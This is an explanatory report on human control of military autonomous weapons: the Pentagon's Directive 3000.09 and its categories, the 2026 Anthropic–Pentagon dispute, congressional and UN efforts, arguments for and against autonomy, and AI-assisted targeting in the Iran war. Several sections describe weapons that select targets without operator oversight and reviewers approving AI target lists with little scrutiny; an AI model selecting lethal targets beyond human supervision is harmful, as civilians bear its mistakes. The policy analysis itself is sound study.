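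Speed and direction also reveal more about a target at sea than on land. An object flying at 900 metres per second just above the waves is almost certainly a missile, whoever launched it. On land, a lorry's movement rarely shows whether it carries ammunition or bread, and even a correctly identified soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender, which makes an attack unlawful. Software that accurately recognises lorries and soldiers would still have to determine what the lorry is carrying and whether the soldier is wounded or surrendering.

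Errors are also more dangerous when real targets are rare, because even an accurate aid can then give mostly false alarms, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A person can recheck each alarm, but a drone searching without a link to an operator would attack the first object it flagged.

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objects to the argument that navies have already proved full automation safe. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he says the equivalent of an unsupervised weapon would be to set an Aegis ship to "auto-special", turn it towards enemy territory and have everybody get off. No navy has tried that, and the long record of Phalanx and Aegis comes from ships whose crews could switch off the automatic mode and, being on board, had a strong reason to watch it.

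## What current rules require of human control

Scharre worked on what became Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive sets conditions for designing, testing and approving weapons with autonomous functions, and a weapon that meets them may fire without a further human order. It bans no class of weapon. News reports often describe it as a ban on fully autonomous weapons, or as a rule that a person must approve every shot, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that it is neither.

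### How the directive sorts weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An autonomous weapon is operator-supervised if it is designed to let a person stop an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

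These categories depend on who selects the target, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, identify them, rank them, time the shot and home in by itself, provided a person chooses what it attacks. A Ukrainian drone that flies the last 500 metres to a vehicle its pilot has marked is therefore semi-autonomous. A Harpy is autonomous, because its operator chooses only a kind of radar and an area. The directive explicitly counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group, but not a model of aircraft.

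Semi-autonomous weapons have a person in the loop, and operator-supervised ones have a person on the loop. Other autonomous weapons have neither. Officials sometimes blur these distinctions. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and much of it explains how to get approval for weapons without an operator in the loop.

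The directive excludes several things, including mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example over a wire. It also excludes software that is not part of a weapon, even if it helps people choose targets. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat such software as a weapon system in its own right. In the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them girls. According to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, the technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, had picked the school because of an out-of-date database. If Baker is right, a rule about which missiles may select their own targets would not have prevented the strike.

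### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon the directive covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A US government paper from 2018 called it a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment in this sense means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A captain who writes the rules for Aegis and then switches on "auto-special" is exercising this judgment, even though the computer picks each target.

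Other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. Its controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and what they must do themselves, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The steering system on the *John S. McCain* did not give its crew this clarity.

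Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and not radically different from the 2012 version. The Pentagon had not intended a radical change. Michael Horowitz, an official who worked on the revision, had told Breaking Defense that the fundamental approach remained sound. A flexible standard has an advantage, because no fixed amount of human involvement would suit both a gun with five seconds to fire and a munition that searches for hours. But it is hard to name a weapon that the directive would clearly rule out for involving too little human judgment.

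### Testing and senior review

Weapons must go through realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If a weapon uses AI, the tests must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly, and later software changes require new tests to check that they have not weakened its safety features. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, a less strict standard than making such attacks as rare as possible.

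It is less certain how well the Pentagon follows its own rules. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that a congressional watchdog found some military AI projects do not closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The directive requires weapons to comply with the Pentagon's AI principles. The directive also relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

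Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a legal review.

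Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at equipment and not at people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, with the same limit on targets
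- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as jamming

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A law now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver and to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

The public learns much less, because officials have repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had been through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the senior review has ever stopped a weapon.

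### The ship's gun and the wingman

In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun is an autonomous weapon, and it counts as operator-supervised because the crew can order it to hold fire. It is exempt from senior review because it defends a crewed ship against missiles that arrive within seconds. In manual mode, where a sailor has to fire it, the gun is semi-autonomous. Without the exemption for defensive weapons, it would still need senior review despite its manual mode, because the directive applies the requirement to any weapon that has an autonomous mode.

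A gun on an uncrewed boat could be exempt from senior review too, if someone supervises it remotely. The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels is slightly wider, because it does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. Scharre's imaginary Aegis ship with nobody aboard would need senior review, since nobody is supervising it.

How the directive classifies an uncrewed wingman depends on what its pilot approves:

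| What the pilot approves | Category | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on one identified aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An attack on a particular group of four aircraft, in any order | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attacks on any enemy fighter that enters an area in the next five minutes | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shots at any missile fired at the pilot's jet | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the pilot can stop them | Probably not, because this defends a crewed aircraft |

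The two "No" answers hold only if the drone cannot also do what the third row describes. A software update could add that mode, and the same drone with the same missiles would then need senior approval.

The Air Force has promised that a person will decide whether its drones release a weapon, which is more than the directive requires. But the "pilot-defined parameters" it allows could fit any of the first three rows of the table, and the third would need senior review. The Air Force could also drop its promise without violating the directive if the senior officials approved.

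The definitions are weak when a drone's radio link is jammed. An operator-supervised weapon is one "designed" to let people intervene, so a drone could arguably keep that label after its link has failed and nobody can stop it. If the pilot chose the target before the link failed, the drone is semi-autonomous, no matter how long ago that was. In both cases, the main protection is the requirement to stay within the time and area the commander intended, which works only if somebody set sensible limits before the flight.

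### Anthropic's two exceptions

US policy allows fully autonomous weapons, so a company that supplies AI for "any lawful use" may be supplying it for such weapons. This became a public dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept any lawful use of their models, Liang reports. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was willing to adapt its terms but refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

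Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon was concerned that Anthropic might disapprove of particular operations and try to limit the military's use of the models. The official who spoke to NOTUS expressed the department's general view that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully.

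The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide when a model is good enough. The Pentagon has its own tests and reviews to decide this, and commanders would struggle if a supplier could object during an operation. Anthropic wanted its judgment of its own product written into the contract, so that a later change in Pentagon policy could not remove it. The dispute was about future weapons, since neither Claude nor any other leading model is publicly known to be inside an autonomous weapon. Claude was reportedly used in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

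On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. A federal court in California granted it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington denied its request for a stay.

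### The June memorandum and the missing update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, made the Pentagon's side of this argument government policy. National security agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

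The memorandum also gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. It does not specify what should change. Its call to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" points towards looser rules, but it requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That is close to having a person on the loop, though the memorandum does not require a person to approve each shot.

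A search in early December, three months after the deadline, found no updated directive or announcement of one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publicising it. The law requires it to explain any change to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, but not to the public. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version available.

Some people who want a new version do not want looser rules. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

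A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent Hegseth six questions about the risks of a rushed update. He asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on friendly forces and protect civilians in countries that host American troops, and whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether enemies might deliberately trigger an accident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. That fear is reasonable, because in 1991 a friendly ship's decoys made a Phalanx fire towards the *Missouri*, and an enemy could try to cause something similar on purpose.

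### Congress and a new command

The directive is only a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put much of it into law through the annual defence bill. Liang describes provisions that would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and return it to manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The provisions would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

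The wording came mostly from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that Kelly's provision would effectively override a looser directive. The committee still largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. "Ultimate human responsibility" would not necessarily require a person to approve each shot. The requirement to supervise and stop a weapon could matter more, since a munition that searches without a radio link would have trouble meeting it.

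The House version left much more to the Pentagon, telling it to update its directive and consider many of the same issues but giving fewer specific instructions. The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text and the House released a version, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that the chambers had not settled everything. It is not yet clear whether the provisions on human responsibility survived.

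Meanwhile the Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is meant to bring together the services' scattered drone efforts and get cheap uncrewed systems into use quickly. The Pentagon wants to nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command working by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Creating the command requires legislation, though the memo suggests that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act in time.

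The announcement did not change the rules on human control, and Directive 3000.09 already applies to combatant commanders. Without senior approval, they may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. This restriction could conflict with Hegseth's plan for operators and engineers to "learn, adapt, and rapidly iterate" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the directive, a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings can also require another senior review. In Ukraine, drone makers change their software every few weeks. A review by three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to be very fast to keep up, so the new command will have a strong reason to ask for exemptions or waivers.

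### The law of war and the Red Cross proposal

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, has no special rule for autonomous weapons, so its general rules apply to them. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. A 1977 treaty also requires the many states that have joined it to check that new weapons are lawful. The United States has not joined but conducts its own reviews.

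Current rules require people to make the legal judgments about an attack, but not to approve each shot. Governments agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. But a commander who sends out a munition to search for three hours has to judge the likely harm to civilians before knowing what it will attack or who will be nearby.

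The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, proposed new binding rules in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those that target people. It would limit the rest in four ways:

- they could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or missiles
- the area, duration and scale of their use would be restricted
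- they could operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- people would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time

A ship's gun that fires at missiles in open water while its crew watches would probably comply. The wingman that may attack any enemy fighter in an area for five minutes might comply over an empty sea while its pilot could still call it off, but it probably would not comply after jamming cut the link. A drone that searches a town for soldiers would be illegal. Under the US directive, the same drone would need approval from senior officials, who would have to be satisfied that it could be used in compliance with the law of war.

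### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2023 the members asked their expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a binding treaty. Like the Red Cross proposal, the group's drafts would ban some weapons and restrict others. At a review conference in November 2026, the members extended the work until 2028, but they still haven't decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

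Many governments want the instrument to require "meaningful human control", under which people must understand a weapon, direct it and be able to limit its use of force. They disagree about how much control that takes, and some of the most powerful military states do not want any binding rule.

The United States argues that existing law is enough and prefers voluntary commitments. In a paper it submitted in 2018, it argued that automatic target selection can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. Its non-binding 2023 declaration on responsible military AI had the support of 58 states a year later. It has also resisted the word "control", preferring the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". In late 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 states supported.

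Russia also considers existing law sufficient and has opposed both a new treaty and a moratorium. In its papers to the expert group, it accepts that people should control weapons but insists that each state should decide how. It objects to moving the talks out of Geneva, where it can block an outcome.

In 2018 China called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, it described lethal weapons as unacceptable only if they act without human control throughout their task, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and can learn beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon. The description would not cover a Phalanx, which its crew can switch off, or probably a Harpy, which attacks only certain radars. China could therefore support its own ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to build.

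Austria, Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico and many other states want a binding treaty. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told a conference in Vienna in 2024 that this was "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". In September 2025 a group of 42 states declared the expert group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross committee had called for a treaty by 2026, a deadline that has passed.

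Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so no single state could block it. Governments similarly went outside the Geneva talks to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties bind only the states that joined them, which do not include the United States, Russia or China.

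## Should military autonomy stop at assisting people?

Armed forces are already deciding how much to automate, though governments may argue about a treaty for years. One proposal is to stop at assistance, so that machines search, sort and advise while a person makes every decision to fire. Galdorisi and Volner (2018) argued for this in *Fielding Unmanned Systems Warfighters Can Employ*, using the car industry as a model. They were writing from a US Navy research centre that develops uncrewed vehicles.

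### The 2018 argument

Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Carmakers set out to build fully autonomous cars, had second thoughts, and turned to cars that assist the driver.
2. Armed machines raise graver concerns than cars do.
3. The military should therefore build augmented intelligence, and keep an operator in the loop whenever a weapon might fire.

For harmless work they accept a person on the loop. A Triton patrol drone takes about 15 hours to fly from San Francisco to Tokyo, mostly over empty ocean. They suggest it send video only of the ships it meets, and alert the operator if a ship behaves oddly. When an armed drone is following a suspected terrorist, they want software to prepare answers to the questions a commander will ask, such as how certain the identification is, who else might die and what the consequences of waiting would be.

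Another reason for military autonomy was to save money. People are the largest cost of most military systems, and the Navy hoped that one sailor could control several vehicles. That arrangement conflicts with keeping an operator in the loop for every shot. If one sailor directs six armed drones and each shot takes five minutes to consider, the last drone could wait half an hour for a decision.

Their rule also has an exception. They quote Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, who believed that only humans should decide to use lethal force but wanted machines to protect troops from attacks "at machine speeds", as the Phalanx gun does.

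### What happened to the cars

The evidence that drivers wanted only assistance was thin even in 2018. Galdorisi and Volner relied on a survey by Azim Shariff, Iyad Rahwan and Jean-François Bonnefon about driverless cars in unavoidable crashes. Most people thought it was more ethical for the car to minimise total deaths, but they preferred to buy one that protected its passengers. A preference for one kind of driverless car over another doesn't show that people want to keep driving.

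Mercedes and BMW have since gone back to assisting drivers, but driverless taxis have spread, and Waymo's have the stronger safety record. The car industry's example now gives a navy as much reason to remove the operator as to keep one.

The claim that armed machines raise graver concerns is more convincing, but whether a machine carries a weapon is a poor basis for limiting its autonomy. A gun that shoots down a missile may kill nobody, while an unarmed program that proposes targets can contribute to many deaths. In *Algorithms of Armageddon*, Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) regretted Google's withdrawal from Project Maven because, they wrote, Maven had nothing to do with armed uncrewed systems, but five years later Maven's successor was helping to choose targets in Iran.

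### Why a good driving record does not transfer to war

A self-driving car shares the road with drivers who nearly always want to avoid a crash, but a military machine faces an enemy who wants it to fail and can study captured weapons to learn how to fool them. A trick that works on one drone will probably work on every drone with the same software.

Armies also have far less data. Suppose a weapon has a probability p of attacking the wrong target. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

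n ≈ 3/p

Testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attack in 1,000 goes wrong. The AI programs that flew the X-62A fighter made 21 flights. Even 3,000 trials would cover only the conditions the testers chose, and the enemy might change its camouflage the next month.

Mistakes are also harder to recognise. Every collision on a road is a failure, so a carmaker can count collisions and work to reduce them. A weapon can destroy a building as its operator ordered, but the attack may still be a mistake, depending on who was inside. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards, regardless of whether a human or a machine made the decision. He told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that without such checks a military cannot know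 whether its tools are making things better or worse.

### The centaur argument

Galdorisi and Volner take their definitions of in, on and out of the loop from Paul Scharre's 2016 article *Centaur Warfighting*. In the subtitle, Scharre calls humans versus automation a "false choice", and he argues that a well-designed system combines the two. The term "centaur" comes from chess, where it refers to a human and a computer playing as a team. Garry Kasparov promoted matches between such teams after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, and for some years they could beat both grandmasters and computers playing alone.

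Scharre distinguishes three roles a person may have in an attack. The essential operator does work that the machine cannot, the moral agent judges whether the attack is right, and the fail-safe stops the attack if the machine malfunctions or the situation changes. This distinction is more useful than asking whether a weapon is autonomous, because a machine can take over the aiming while a person still makes the moral judgment.

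Scharre also acknowledges that the partnership needs enough time and a working link. Another limit has since appeared in chess, where computers now play so well that a human partner adds little. Similarly, in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, adding a person to an AI that was better than the person usually made the decision worse. As machines improve, the case for keeping a human as the essential operator will weaken. The case for keeping a human as a moral agent does not depend on who is better at recognising tanks, but that person must understand the attack well enough to judge it.

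### The case for more autonomy

Speed is the most common argument for letting military autonomy go beyond assisting people. Americans for Responsible Innovation worries about autonomous weapons but accepts that AI processes information at a speed and scale no human team can match, which helps a force act before its enemy does. Galdorisi and Tangredi argue that the speed of war often exceeds the brain's ability to decide correctly. This is plainly true when a missile is 30 seconds from a ship, but much less so when the target is a building. The White House counted 1,450 industrial targets among those the United States struck in Iran, and it is hard to see why anyone would need to decide within seconds whether to strike a factory.

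Away from ships, jamming is a better argument for autonomy. A drone that needs approval for every shot cannot fire once jamming cuts its link, and neither optical fibre nor advance approval fully solves this. The argument is strongest for attacks on military equipment in empty places, where losing the chance to call off an attack matters least.

Autonomous weapons could also keep soldiers out of danger, though remote control already provides much of this protection. Autonomy adds to it when operators would otherwise have to stay close to the enemy. Drone pilots in Ukraine often work near the front, where Russian forces hunt them, and drones that needed less steering could let them work from further back.

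The strongest moral argument for going beyond assistance is that machines might make fewer terrible mistakes than people. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made this case in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot does not need to shoot first to save itself, and it does not take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. He thought future robots could behave better than soldiers in some narrow situations.

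Well-trained soldiers with good information also make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He accepts that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but opposes letting it make the decision.

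Arkin's argument needs evidence that is not yet public. A fair trial would compare an autonomous weapon with a soldier who has AI assistance, since armies can already provide that assistance. It would also have to account for repeated mistakes, because faulty software can make the same mistake in every weapon that runs it, while a frightened soldier may shoot the wrong person once.

The last argument is that rivals will not hold back. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). Galdorisi and Volner expect America's enemies to ignore the legal and moral limits that America observes. But an unreliable weapon does not become useful because the enemy has one too, as Patriot's shootdowns of friendly crews in 2003 show. The argument is stronger against a treaty banning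 autonomous weapons. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, but a ban on autonomous weapons would be much harder to verify because nobody can tell from outside whether a drone's software waits for human approval.

### The case for limits

Ramos would allow autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to judge which from context. He argues that more data will never solve this, because AI computes and does not judge. That prediction is weaker than his distinction between settings, since it covers systems that nobody has built. The distinction is stronger because public tests of AI in combat have mostly involved aircraft with no civilians nearby. But targets in the air can be hard to identify too. In 1988 a US warship shot down Iran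 Air flight 655, a passenger plane, after its crew mistook it for a fighter jet.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer could not predict the choice, the commander did not make it, and punishing a machine is meaningless. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible, and that using the weapon is therefore unethical.

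The best reply is that a commander is responsible for releasing a weapon whose behaviour is unpredictable, just as an officer is responsible for firing artillery into a town without looking. This is convincing if the commander knew the risk, but less so if the weapon had passed every test and then did something nobody expected. Galdorisi and Volner agree that people remain responsible for what they delegate, but doubt that an operator can fulfil that responsibility while wondering what the machine is doing.

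In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued on grounds of human dignity that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, even if they could follow the law. On this view, someone should at least recognise that the target is a human being before killing them. Critics answer that an artillery crew rarely sees its victims either, and that being killed by a shell is no more dignified than being killed by a robot. If the dignity argument succeeds, it also counts against many older weapons, including mines, but not against a gun that only shoots at missiles.

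Autonomous weapons could also start or widen a war by accident, especially if two of them react to each other before anyone can intervene. In a RAND Corporation war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game is weak evidence, and people escalate by mistake too. Uncrewed machines can also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If the drone's software had been able to shoot back, he might not have had that choice.

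Finally, leaders may use force more readily if they do not have to risk their own soldiers. The same is true of cruise missiles and remotely controlled drones, and the lower risk to soldiers could also make it easier to protect people from a massacre. AI that only assists people can also tempt leaders to use force. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes in Iran with victory. By July the American commander had reportedly warned Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

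### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The main controversy of 2026 was about the kind of system Galdorisi and Volner recommended. Before and during the US attack on Iran, which began on 28 February, officers used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it also helps officers rank targets and suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon. A person is supposed to review every target.

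American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to the White House. On the first day, at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Estimates of the dead range from 156 to more than 170, most of them children.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Maven helped to select and rank targets | Senior US officials have said so |
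| An American missile hit the school | UN investigators and, reportedly, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry reached this conclusion; the government has not accepted responsibility |
| The target information was out of date | US officials have said so anonymously, and satellite images support it |
| AI proposed the school as a target | Disputed |
| The reviewer had only seconds to approve it | Not established |

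Accounts of the AI's role differ widely. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. Klare says it is unclear whether AI contributed to the school strike, but also describes a preliminary military assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision.

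Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They think the compound was probably on a list that analysts had built over decades and military lawyers had examined. The school had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but the analyst's software was not connected to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

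If this is right, people missed the mistake for years. More time to approve the strike would have helped only if someone had used it to look for new information. Software that compared old and new satellite images might have saved the school, and Albergotti reports that even an internet search could have revealed that the school was there. That supports augmented intelligence, although his sources may have wanted to protect the military's AI programme.

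The strike also shows that keeping people involved does not guarantee that anyone will answer for a mistake. UN investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). They found that the United States had acted recklessly and called its failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The US government rejected the findings and had not released its own investigation by late November, nine months after the strike.

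### Whether a quick approval protects anyone

In the best-known allegation of hasty approval, the Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers spent only seconds checking each person in Gaza whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant. Just Security cites reports that operators often treated Lavender's output as if it were a human decision. The Israeli military disputed the account and said the program was a database for comparing intelligence sources. These allegations are not evidence of how American officers used Maven.

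Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, argues that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. That depends on how many people there are and how long they take:

| Time spent on each target | Reviewers needed around the clock for 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 minutes | 7 |
| 1 hour | 42 |
| 4 hours | 167 |

A large military could find 167 analysts, and it could check many targets before a war begins, so the number of strikes doesn't prove that nobody examined the targets. Inadequate review is a greater concern later in a war, when software can produce new target lists in minutes. Feldstein describes the time available for review as "exceedingly small", but no public figures show how long reviewers had or how many proposals they rejected.

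How carefully people check the software's proposals makes a large difference. Suppose it proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the mistakes would leave 10, while hurried ones who catch 10 per cent would leave 45. More accurate software would help, but the total number of mistakes could still rise if the work speeds up. A team that finds 100 targets a day by hand and gets 5 per cent wrong makes five mistakes a day. If software lets it find 1,000 a day and only 2 per cent are wrong, it makes 20.

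To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the same database, enough time to examine it, and the authority to refuse. Galdorisi and Volner's proposal falls short because the machine that recommends a strike would also supply the reasons for and against it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that tests of AI models show little about how people use them in a hierarchy, under stress and with little time.

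For these reasons, some critics now consider even AI that only assists people unsafe. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Task & Purpose reports that Joseph Votel, a retired American general, favours using AI to help select targets because it can search data much faster than people. David Deptula, another retired general, draws the line between AI that supports an attack and AI that controls it. That distinction is hard to make in practice if an officer approves everything the software proposes.

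A moratorium would also prevent the image comparison that might have spared the school in Minab. A narrower rule could let militaries use AI to look for reasons not to attack, while limiting how they use it to generate targets. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't build them. Militaries would also need better records of when they use AI. Tech Policy Press reports that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in strikes on Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

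### Three places to stop

Armed forces could require a person to approve each attack, let the machine attack unless a supervisor vetoes it, or set limits beforehand on what it may attack, where and for how long. The choice matters most when the person is distracted or the link fails:

| Rule | If nobody responds | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | The weapon does not fire | A chance to reject each target, and a clear record of who approved it | Slower reactions, more staff, and weapons that jamming can disarm |
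| Supervision with a veto | The weapon fires | Fast defence, with a chance to stop a mistake | Constant attention, a working link and enough time to intervene |
| Limits set beforehand | The weapon fires within its limits | Use under jamming, with some control over where harm can occur | No chance to respond to a change the planners did not foresee |

Requiring a person to approve each attack protects civilians best when the attack can wait and the reviewer has independent evidence. It protects them much less when the reviewer approves out of habit. The big advantage of requiring approval is that the weapon doesn't fire if the operator is inattentive, whereas under a veto the attack would go ahead. A veto therefore makes sense for a ship under missile attack, where not firing could kill the crew, but much less sense for a drone over a town.

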